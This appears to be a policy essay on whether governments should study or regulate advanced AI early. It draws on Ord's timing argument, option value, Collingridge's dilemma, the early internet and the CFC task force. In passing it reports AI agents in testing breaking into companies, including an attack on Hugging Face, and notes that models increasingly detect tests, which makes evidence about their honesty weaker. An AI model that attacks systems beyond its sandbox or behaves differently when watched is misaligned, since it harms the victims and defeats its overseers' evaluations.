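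According to GovAI, the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies the agents had broken into, and the AI firms' own disclosures. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was limited and voluntary, and left important questions open. If the government had agreed on definitions and a reporting channel in 2025, it could have started a proper investigation in July. This work took little time once the government made it a priority. The agencies published their guidance 12 days after the Force was announced.

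The Force is still early on some of the risks in its mandate. The incidents that led up to it involved computer systems and false submissions, and none on the public record was a biological attack, so the science advisers can still examine biosecurity before a disaster narrows the government's choices. The same is true of AI systems that are much harder to control than today's. For those risks, the White House set its own deadline of 12 February, and the Force could still use the time to propose powers it lacks.

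## How could early study improve later policy?

The simplest case for early study is that some of the work is already done when a government needs it. The federal guidance on AI incidents, for example, did not yet exist when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Early study might also influence designs before they become hard to change, train people who will be useful whatever happens, leave a proposal ready for when politicians want one, or produce evidence nobody would otherwise have collected. It can bring some of these benefits without the others, and they don't all call for the same kind of work.

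### What should come early, and what can wait?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He was writing for people deciding how to spend their own time and money, but a government faces much the same choice.

His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that another risk was greater, or that the industry would have done the work anyway. A detailed AI rulebook written in 2016 would have had the same problem. The White House's advisers expected separate systems for separate jobs, so they might well have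 written separate rules for translation and medical advice, and failed to cover a general-purpose model that does both.

Ord also gives four reasons for starting sooner:

- **Course setting** is work on choosing the right direction. The earlier people correct a mistaken course, the longer they benefit.
- **Self-improvement** is a lasting gain in ability that takes little upkeep, such as a university degree or a better-run organisation.
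- **Growth** is work that increases how much others can do later. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to happen one after another. Builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord is least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

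He then guesses that specific research done now could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He has no data for either number, and he doesn't say exactly what he is comparing the second one with. If he means an hour of later research, early work on growth or direction could be worth more than a hundred times as much as specific research done now.

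The two kinds of work are harder to separate in practice. Ord accepts that people may need to do some direct research early, to learn whether a risk is real or to make the subject respectable enough to attract other researchers. One reader, replying on an online forum to the Global Priorities Project version of the essay, went further. He argued that people learn things from hands-on research that they cannot learn from planning, and that those who only talk about research attract others who like to talk. This is a fair warning for task forces, whose members can spend a year holding hearings without running any tests.

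Ord's advice also assumed there was plenty of time. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Leading researchers put the date at 2050. Many forecasters now expect it within a few years, which affects almost every part of his reasoning.

| Consideration | If the threat is 30 years away | If it is five years away |
|---|---|---|
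| Nearsightedness | Specific plans may well address the wrong problem | Dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones, so specific work is a safer bet |
| Course setting | A correction pays off for decades | It pays off for less time, but there may be no second chance to make it |
| Self-improvement | Two years of training leave 28 years to use it | Two years of training leave three |
| Growth | Money earning 3 per cent a year more than doubles | The same money grows by about 16 per cent |
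| Serial depth | There is time for nearly any sequence of steps | Anything that takes several years must start now |

A shorter forecast therefore favours direct work, such as writing the test, the definition and the draft bill now, over building a profession that might later write better ones. But the date is still uncertain. Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too thin to settle it and that people should plan their combined efforts around that uncertainty.

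One forum commenter gave a reason to take the early dates for dangerous AI seriously even if they are not the most likely. If AI might become dangerous in either ten or 50 years, and most safety work will happen after year 20, then work done now matters much more in the ten-year case, because few other people will have done any. Another reader objected that whoever solves the easy problems first only leaves harder ones for everyone else. That is true if the others start before AI becomes dangerous, but in the ten-year case they would start too late.

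### Lead time

Before a government can sensibly ban the release of any model that could help a novice break into a hospital's computers, officials have to hire people who understand such attacks. Those people must build a test, run it on enough models to learn how to interpret the scores, and agree on a score that counts as dangerous. Officials can then draft the rule, pass it and train inspectors. If all this takes three years, and a task force completes the first year's work before the danger is obvious, the rule can take effect a year sooner.

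*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that a wait-and-see approach to AI will be "woefully inadequate" for many risks because effective safeguards take time to develop.

Starting early saves time only if the steps must be done in order and the early ones don't have to be repeated. Britain's experience is mixed on both points. Hogarth's taskforce hired a respectable research team within months, so money and a prime minister's attention can speed up recruitment a great deal. When the strongest models beat the Zero Energy range, the team needed a new range and could reuse only what it had learned about building them.

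Legislation is harder to speed up. Even with extra staff, the EU's AI Act would still have needed the agreement of a parliament and 27 governments. Starting early helps most with this kind of work. It helps much less with a document that officials can write in two weeks, which is usually delayed because nobody has asked for it. The argument for starting early would be very weak if governments that started late regularly caught up by spending more.

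### Expertise and contacts

A government can't know whether its next AI emergency will be a stolen model, a runaway agent or an attack on a water company, but it would want many of the same people to deal with all three. A study brings officials together with engineers and academics. They learn one another's vocabulary, whose judgement to trust, and whom to call in an emergency. Ord thinks general resources such as money and political influence are especially useful when the future is hard to foresee, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. The same should be true of a capable team.

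The British institute is good evidence for this. Ministers set up its predecessor largely to build and buy AI, but the institute's staff have since worked on biological safeguards, hacking and political persuasion.

Ord's condition for self-improvement, though, is that the gain should last with little upkeep, and technical knowledge of AI needs a lot. An expert on the chatbots of 2023 who stopped reading that year would be of limited help with the agents of 2026. Personal contacts and knowledge of how government works last longer, but the members of a temporary body take these with them when they leave. Some may join a company, as Cuéllar did. If they join a public agency instead, the public benefits more directly from their expertise.

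A study has built nothing lasting if officials facing the next crisis turn to strangers and start from scratch. To maintain the contacts made during a study, Egan and colleagues propose an interagency working group on AI and national security, and regular exercises in which companies, agencies and non-profits rehearse an incident together.

### Path dependence

Early choices can make later alternatives more expensive, an effect known as path dependence. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses "lock-in" only when a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. In 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that they lose it as equipment, money and habits build up around their choices. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of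 early US Senate hearings on AI, quotes the passage.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) applies the idea to African governments, which have had little part in designing the rules for advanced AI. If they put off studying it, they may have to live with infrastructure and standards that other countries chose to suit themselves.

The argument assumes that people have a choice at the start. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises AI forecasts in which technology develops under its own momentum and society merely reacts. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

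The California working group's main example of path dependence is the internet. As Bommasani and colleagues tell it, the US Defense Department built the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another. Experts soon warned of security problems. A 1976 article described 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and argued that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily.

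In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers, now known as the Morris worm. He wanted to count the computers on the internet, but he lost control of the program, and within a day it had infected 5 to 10 per cent of them. A court gave him probation, a fine and community service, but the network's underlying weaknesses remained. A single research agency could once have decided on major changes to the network, but by 2002 it had spread so widely that any such change affected commercial service providers, governments, copyright owners and millions of users. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses had effectively become locked in.

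They are less clear about the cost. They say the missed opportunity costs the United States millions of dollars a year, but they also cite an estimate that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be more than $200 billion. A better design would not have prevented all of these losses, since a fraudster can trick someone into revealing a password on any network.

### Would a task force have made the internet safer?

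The Pentagon had a task force on computer security before the ARPANET existed. In the spring of 1967, the computer scientist Willis Ware described in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967) how outsiders might tap the lines of shared computers or steal their files, and he asked whether foreign intelligence services would target computer networks. By October he was chairing the task force, whose members included officials from the CIA and the National Security Agency.

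Another member was Lawrence Roberts, who ran the project to build the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*, he had turned that job down twice.

The task force reported in February 1970, within a year or so of the Arpanet's launch and before engineers wrote the protocols that later joined separate networks into the internet. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) found that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which vetted people worked at guarded terminals, but not an open one with unvetted users and unprotected lines. The members wanted to influence designers to build security into future computers "before the fact".

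The task force's members were experts who studied the problem early, and they included the head of the network project, yet the internet still developed insecurely. This was partly because of their mandate. The Pentagon had asked how to protect classified information in shared computers and did not have a public network in mind. It also kept the report classified for nine years. Ware (2000), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a note announcing the online edition, nonetheless credited the report with launching computer security in the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere.

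The main obstacle was that nobody knew how to secure an open system. Leyden (2014) reports in *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* that in the mid-1970s engineers hoped to include encryption in the original internet protocols. The relevant government work was secret, and researchers outside government had not yet published a practical method. According to Times Higher Education, Steve Lukasik, a former head of the agency responsible, said in 2000 that the builders had also deliberately avoided the question of security to get the job done.

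The Morris worm is also weaker evidence of lock-in than it seems. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Computer Security* (1989) that the worm spread mainly through two flaws in widely used software and lax password management. Vendors could repair the software and users could change their passwords without redesigning the network, but they often failed to do so. Intruders who broke into other systems after the worm used a known flaw. In one case the vendor had not supplied the repair, and in another the site had not installed it.

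A stricter design would have had a drawback too, because central control could have slowed the network's growth. The number of host computers listed on the network rose from about 200 in 1982 to more than 60,000 in early 1989, and an official at the research agency told GAO that decentralised management had given the internet the flexibility to grow. The number of hosts had tripled in the last two years of that period, so if a central authority had delayed growth by two years, the 1989 network would have been a third of its actual size. That would have been a large sacrifice to prevent a worm that most sites had cleared up within two days. It might have been worthwhile to prevent decades of cybercrime, but in 1970 nobody could show that a particular design would do so.

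A task force could more realistically have secured simple precautions, such as an office responsible for security across the network, an emergency response team, and a routine for distributing software fixes. Agencies set up response centres only after the worm, and in June 1989 GAO was still recommending that someone take overall responsibility for network security. These measures required no new inventions and would hardly have slowed the network's growth.

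AI developers have some advantages over the internet's builders. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers can test AI systems in isolation and have more control over their release. However, the attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can lock systems into paths that later regulation struggles to correct, and recommends designing policies from the outset so that they can be revised or reversed.

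Path dependence is a good reason for early action only when a better design exists, is affordable, and would be expensive to switch to later. In 1970, for example, the better design did not exist yet.

### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly take up some subjects and ignore others. He based his answer largely on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly independently. A disaster or a new statistic draws attention to a problem. Specialists refine their favourite proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when attention to a problem, an available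 proposal and political willingness coincide, and it soon closes as attention moves elsewhere or the people in office change.

A proposal therefore has to exist before the window opens. Kingdon found that the proposals that survive are usually workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. A task force can improve a proposal in all three respects by finding out who objects and why, and by settling the technical details while there is still time to debate them. California's working group did something like this for SB 53.

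Having a proposal ready is not always enough to get it passed. Obernolte and Trahan released their federal bill a month before the attack on Hugging Face, which was the sort of event that ought to create an opportunity to pass legislation, but the bill was still only a draft in December.

Something similar happened after the Morris worm. Ware's report had been public for nine years by then, and the Pentagon's research agency soon paid for another study, the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). In 1997 a presidential commission warned that the cost of improving security would rise "if we procrastinate", as quoted in the National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007). The council still described a "sorry state of information security" in 2002, according to Government Executive's *Agencies need to focus on cybersecurity now--or else* (2002).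 Washington had plenty of studies and proposals, but nobody had the authority to adopt them for the whole internet.

Kingdon also noticed that advocates attach their favourite solutions to whatever problem is in the news. After an attack by runaway agents, Congress might pass a bill on deepfakes simply because it was already drafted. Contingency plans for specific events reduce this danger. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues recommended that the White House plan how to make testing and information-sharing compulsory if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. Eleven months later, the Super Intelligence Force made a vague demand for incident reports, which suggests that no such plan was ready.

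Kingdon's account would give little support to early study if legislators could write equally good laws from scratch while public attention lasted, or if ready proposals repeatedly went unused when policy windows opened. A few months of inaction in Congress is too short a period to judge by.

### Evidence that would not otherwise exist

Early study can summarise existing knowledge or produce new evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating" policies, such as disclosure rules, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. A government funds or requires a record, and officials later use the accumulated evidence to target rules more precisely.

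Officials can also get evidence by relaxing a rule. In 1970, Pentagon security policy prohibited running the kind of shared computer systems that Ware's task force had studied. The task force asked for a change to the policy, with interim standards, so that contractors and military centres could run such systems and learn from them.

One reason to study a technology early is that some evidence is difficult or impossible to collect later. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. To measure this, researchers need to know how well novices perform a task without AI, which becomes harder to establish once nearly everyone uses it. Incidents also need to be logged as they happen. The size of the Morris worm's attack, for example, is uncertain, and GAO could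 say only that it had "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers.

New evidence improves policy only if nobody else would have produced it and it could change a decision. Britain's testing work more clearly meets the first condition than the second, because ministers have not yet turned the results into binding rules. A task force can ask ministers in advance which result would change their minds. If they can't name one, more testing is unlikely to affect the law.

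Most task forces also cannot obtain some evidence because they lack the subpoena power that California's attorney general used on OpenAI. They can still design a reporting requirement and recommend which agency should enforce it.

### Which early work is the best bet?

An incident-reporting system has the strongest case, because it would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in five years or 30. Running it trains the officials who read the reports and builds a record that nobody could reconstruct afterwards. It can begin as a voluntary arrangement and become a legal duty when a policy window opens. The definitions will need revising, as California learned when those in SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, but revising a working system takes less time than starting one. A permanent testing team is a good investment for similar reasons, if it has the money to keep replacing its tests.

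Draft legislation is worth preparing if it concentrates on provisions that will last, such as a clause on who may demand information from a developer, which should still make sense in ten years. A list of dangerous capabilities or a threshold for training compute may be out of date within two years, so the draft should leave those to an agency that can update them.

Writing detailed technical rules for systems that do not exist yet is the riskiest approach, because the nearsightedness Ord describes fully applies to it. Redesigning the technology is nearly as risky unless engineers already have a better design. Ware's task force did not have one, so it sensibly asked for a research programme on open systems.

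## When is it better to wait for evidence?

Ware's task force had to wait for a secure design, but governments often have good reasons to wait even when they could act. Early rules can be expensive, address the wrong danger and be hard to repeal, and a few more years of experience may show they were unnecessary. But waiting helps only if better evidence arrives before the harm does.

### Collingridge's dilemma

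In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that societies tend to understand a technology too late to control it. While the technology is new, a government could easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, path dependence has set in and, as quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

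People who think the bigger problem is how little is known about a technology early on conclude that a government should wait, while those more worried that the technology will be hard to change once it is entrenched conclude that it should start at once.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about 40 years of managing environmental and safety risks and finds the dilemma real but not hopeless. Governments did well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. Chemists, for example, already know what a new engine's exhaust contains and where it goes. Rules usually came late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they did come, because the case for control got easier to make as the industry grew and cleaner methods improved. The article adds that catching up counts as success only if nothing in nature collapses suddenly or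 permanently in the meantime.

Governments also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where disasters are rare and hard to predict. They supervised a fairly small number of expert operators, who built precautions into equipment, training and daily routine. Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill some 4,000 more through cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. These figures count against Collingridge's view that nuclear power showed his dilemma at its worst.

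The hardest cases involved new causes of harm, harms that depend on how people react to a technology, and broad capabilities that are difficult to define. Advanced AI has risks of nearly every type. An AI agent that steals a password does the same damage as a human thief, and security experts already know most of the defences, so there is little to gain by waiting. Emotional dependence on chatbots varies with how people use them, and researchers can learn about it only by watching real users. Loss of control over an AI system is a new kind of danger, so researchers know little about it early on. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so supervising them is easier now than it will be if there are hundreds.

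The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice between acting too soon and too late, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Collingridge worried about how firmly a technology takes hold, but this dilemma arises because AI capabilities improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

Evidence doesn't always improve with time. Evidence about models' hacking ability has improved, and Britain's institute can count how many simulated networks a model takes over. Evidence about their honesty or obedience may be getting worse, because models are increasingly able to detect tests. A reassuring result in 2027 could therefore be weaker evidence than the same result in 2023.

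### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher studied when it is better to wait before making a decision that can't be undone, such as developing a piece of wild land. A government that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, when it may know more. Arrow and Fisher showed that being able to decide later has a value of its own, now usually called option value.

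Suppose a dam is equally likely to bring a long-run gain of 30 or a loss of 20. Building it now is worth 5 on average. If the government waits a year and learns which it will be, it builds only in the good case, and its average result is half of 30, or 15. The option value is the difference, 10. In general, it is the average of the best choices made *after* learning the facts, minus the value of the best single choice made *before*:

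option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes. The result can never be negative, because free information that arrives in time cannot make the best choice worse. But if the dam would earn more than 10 in its first year, the government should build at once rather than wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the original result against a critic who had confused the value of the option with the overall benefit of preservation.

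Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the option to postpone a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker expects to learn something. A government that puts off AI rules for two years without funding tests, collecting incident reports or hiring anyone to read them gets little of this benefit.

The argument also depends on which step is harder to undo. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, so a government may have reason to delay a rule as well as a technology. It could repeal a duty to report incidents fairly easily. A large licensing system would be harder to dismantle, because the officials who run it and the companies that have already paid to comply might defend it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Option value is therefore a reason to wait before setting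 up a large licensing system, but also a reason to take care before releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

### How quickly should people adopt a risky technology?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model economy, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a disastrous flaw. If disaster strikes, some of the industries that switched cannot switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage. An industry should therefore switch only when this year's gain is larger than

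(chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (value lost as a result).

In the main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the industries that have switched would be stuck. At the start, the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent a year, and multiplying that by the share of industries that would be stuck gives about one in 200. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.

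Even so, the best pace of adoption in the model is very slow. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. Even the safest industry should wait for the first 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because faster improvement makes a disaster worse and makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay hardly matters. Faster improvement is a reason to wait only when the possible damage is large, and when the damage is small it is a reason to adopt sooner.

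The model supports delaying the technology, not its regulation. Companies bear only part of the damage they may cause, so without intervention they adopt too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use of the technology, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. To do either, a government has to know which industries those are, which is a good subject for an early study. Actual adoption has been much faster than the model's slow curve. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

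The model's weakest assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changed that assumption and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If people discover harms only through real use, faster adoption brings the benefits forward and reveals the problems sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

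This is the best economic argument against holding AI back, but it doesn't justify full release. Fisher and Hanemann dealt with the same problem in offshore oil. Sometimes only drilling can show whether there is oil, and then a company should drill a few exploratory wells before it develops the whole field. They thought researchers could usually learn about environmental harm without any development. Likewise, a government could try an AI tutor in 50 schools before allowing it in every school, and it can measure a model's hacking skill without releasing the model.

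Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar policy using a different model. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a controlled trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. The attack on Hugging Face shows a risk in this approach, because it began in what was supposed to be a controlled trial.

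### Existing law, resilience and preparation

Some writers doubt that governments can predict technology well enough to prepare for it early. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which people may try new things without asking first. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) summarises his view as saying that the government should enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. One attraction of this approach is that officials don't have to guess which harms will occur, because courts deal with the ones that do.

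Existing law can reach AI companies, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows, but the state sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. That may be soon enough for a data breach, where a court can order repairs and payment, but a lawsuit would be no help after an engineered pandemic.

Winter and Bullock share much of Thierer's scepticism. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers almost immediately made largely obsolete. But they argue that no sensible person would leave nuclear weapons to the market, and that AI with comparable military importance would need some rules too. They add that an unprepared government may regulate harshly because it doesn't know what it is doing. They would put few burdens on companies for now but spend heavily on public expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers.

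This is close to what a good task force could recommend, but Winter and Bullock understate the drawbacks. They would spend almost unlimited sums because they think even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the expense. But money cannot quickly produce more people who understand frontier models, and every specialist a government hires to work on an unlikely danger is unavailable to work on a likely one. Flexible powers can also harm companies, as the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic showed.

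In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise their work around a new tool. They think this will give society time to respond. They prioritise resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and distrust plans to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They still support early study and want governments to gather evidence and build technical expertise. Both contributed to Bengio's report.

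The forecast of slow adoption is about how quickly people put AI to work, not how quickly it improves, so rapid progress in mathematics or hacking does not refute it. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case to answer, because the models were still in testing and slow adoption gave no protection. Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital has to update its software and rehearse working without computers before an attack, and its managers need somebody to tell them what sort of attack to expect.

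### How often are alarms false?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and found that only four were. They counted a case as a false alarm if a government had regulated and later evidence had shown, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the feared risk was absent. The finding bears on a common objection to early rules, that governments frighten easily and regulate dangers that don't exist.

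| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four cases were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. The vaccination campaign is the most instructive for anyone deciding whether to wait.

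In January 1976, a new flu strain similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One scientific adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease began to spread. A few officials considered this during a break in a meeting and rejected it because they doubted that they could distribute the doses in time. In 1957, only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached patients before a pandemic flu spread widely. The 1976 strain never caused a pandemic. Doctors found a rare nerve disorder more often in vaccinated people, and the government stopped the campaign after 40 million vaccinations.

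The adviser's plan would have kept the choice open, but only a country that could deliver vaccine quickly could have followed it safely. This kind of preparation makes waiting safer, and a government can begin it without being sure the danger is real.

The review's count of four false alarms is less reliable than it looks. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for labelling many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, the study treated regulators' deliberately cautious estimates as true values. Of the 32 cases the review classed as either real or false, one in eight was a false alarm. If ten of the "real" risks were actually undecided, the share would rise to almost one in five.

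The review's definition of a false alarm matters at least as much. It excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, although frightened parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children. It classifies genetically modified crops as undecided, so strict rules on them cannot count as a mistake. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored, but they didn't count ignored warnings in the same way.

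Nuclear power is a less clear example of over-regulation than it is often taken to be. Winter and Bullock suggest that excessive rules on reactors arguably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. But American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so fear of accidents was at most part of the reason for the deferrals.

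The review is good evidence that many supposed false alarms were not false, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a new warning about AI is to be false. Governments are also inconsistent about how much evidence should trigger action. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European laws and court rulings and found that legislators did not consistently follow the European Commission's guidance. A task force could usefully propose a standard for how much evidence is enough before a particular company or product is in dispute.

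### What is an early study worth?

A simple calculation brings these arguments together. Suppose a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being seriously dangerous. Rules would cost society 15, in any unit you like. If the danger is real, it will do 20 of damage with timely rules and 100 with late ones. The government has three options:

- **Regulate now.** It pays for the rules whether or not it needs them, so the expected cost is 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 19.
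- **Wait.** It pays nothing if the technology is safe. If not, it suffers the full damage and then pays for rules anyway, so the expected cost is 0.2 × (100 + 15) = 23.
- **Study now.** For a cost of 1, a task force finds out whether the danger is real and writes a plan. The government adopts the plan in time with probability *q*, and otherwise acts late. The expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × [35*q* + 115(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to 24 − 16*q*.

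Study costs less than waiting if *q* is above 1/16, or about 6 per cent, and less than regulating now if *q* is above 5/16, or about 31 per cent. So a task force that governments usually ignore can be better than doing nothing, but it has to be considerably more successful to justify delaying rules that would work. If the government always adopted the plan in time, study would cost only 8.

The answer changes with the chance that the danger is real:

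| Chance of serious danger | Regulate now | Wait | Study now | Study is cheapest if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 11.5 | 12.5 − 8*q* | 13% |
| 20% | 19 | 23 | 24 − 16*q* | 31% |
| 50% | 25 | 57.5 | 58.5 − 40*q* | 84% |

When the danger is unlikely, the main alternative to studying it is waiting, so even a modest chance that the government will adopt a study's recommendations is enough to justify the study. A government should usually regulate without waiting for the report if the danger is as likely as not.

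The value of *q* depends partly on the government, and researchers have measured how often governments follow commissions' recommendations. It also depends on whether the technology causes small accidents before large ones. If it does, a small accident may open a policy window in time. If the first visible sign is the catastrophe itself, *q* is close to zero. Studying then costs 24, slightly more than waiting, and regulating now is the best of the three options. The testing incidents of 2026 were useful warnings, but an engineered virus might cause a catastrophe without one.

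The example favors early rules by assuming that they work as well as rules written after a study. If officials misunderstand the technology and their early rules reduce the damage only from 100 to 60, regulating now would cost 27, more than waiting. Early rules are worth adopting only if they prevent at least 60 of the 100 in damage, which is the strongest reason to wait when nobody understands the danger.

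The example also overstates the value of a study by assuming that it always gets the right answer. Overlooking a quarter of real dangers reduces a task force's value about as much as lowering *q* by a quarter. If a task force wrongly judges a safe technology dangerous one time in ten, this adds up to 0.8 × 0.1 × 15 = 1.2 to the expected loss, provided the government follows its advice. The example also assumes that *q* is the same whatever a government would otherwise have done, although some politicians commission a study to avoid passing a rule that they could have passed.

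Very large losses change the result most. If late rules meant damage of 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would cost 203 and regulating now would still cost 19. Study would be the cheapest option only if *q* were above 94 per cent, and no task force can count on that. The calculation fits human extinction even less well, because nobody would be left to make late rules. For dangers on that scale, a study is a poor substitute for precautions already known to work, though it may be the only way to find precautions that do.

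In practice, a government can also combine the options, as several did when they studied nanotechnology while applying existing law to it. Suppose a duty to report incidents costs 2 and raises *q* from 30 to 60 per cent by revealing small failures early. In the original example, this duty would save 4.8. A government could raise *q* further by announcing in advance which test result or type of incident will put the task force's plan into effect.

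## What happened when governments studied earlier technologies in advance?

In 1975, an American task force did something close to studying a technology in advance. It advised regulators to start restricting two chemicals if a second study confirmed its findings, and it named a date by which the limits could take effect. The limits took effect nine months after that date, but years before anyone reported measuring serious damage.

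Governments also studied recombinant DNA, embryo research and nanotechnology early, with quite different results. Useful questions about each case are what people knew at the start, how long it took to make a rule, and what would probably have happened without the study.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators and to push deodorant and hairspray out of cans, and valued them because they react with almost nothing. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability made the gases dangerous. With nothing to destroy them near the ground, they would drift up to the stratosphere over several years, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release their chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that blocks most of the sun's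 harmful ultraviolet radiation. The theory came from laboratory work and calculation, and no instrument had yet detected any loss of ozone.

*Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission in November 1974 to ban CFC spray cans immediately. In January 1975, two federal councils created the Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (IMOS), with members from 13 government bodies.

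In its report that June, the IMOS Task Force (1975) called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". It estimated that past releases had probably removed 0.5 to 1 per cent of the ozone layer, and that releases at the 1972 rate would eventually remove about 7 per cent. Its middle estimate was that each 1 per cent lost would cause 6,000 more cases a year of the less dangerous skin cancers in the United States. A 7 per cent loss would therefore cause at least 42,000 more cases a year, about 420 of them fatal.

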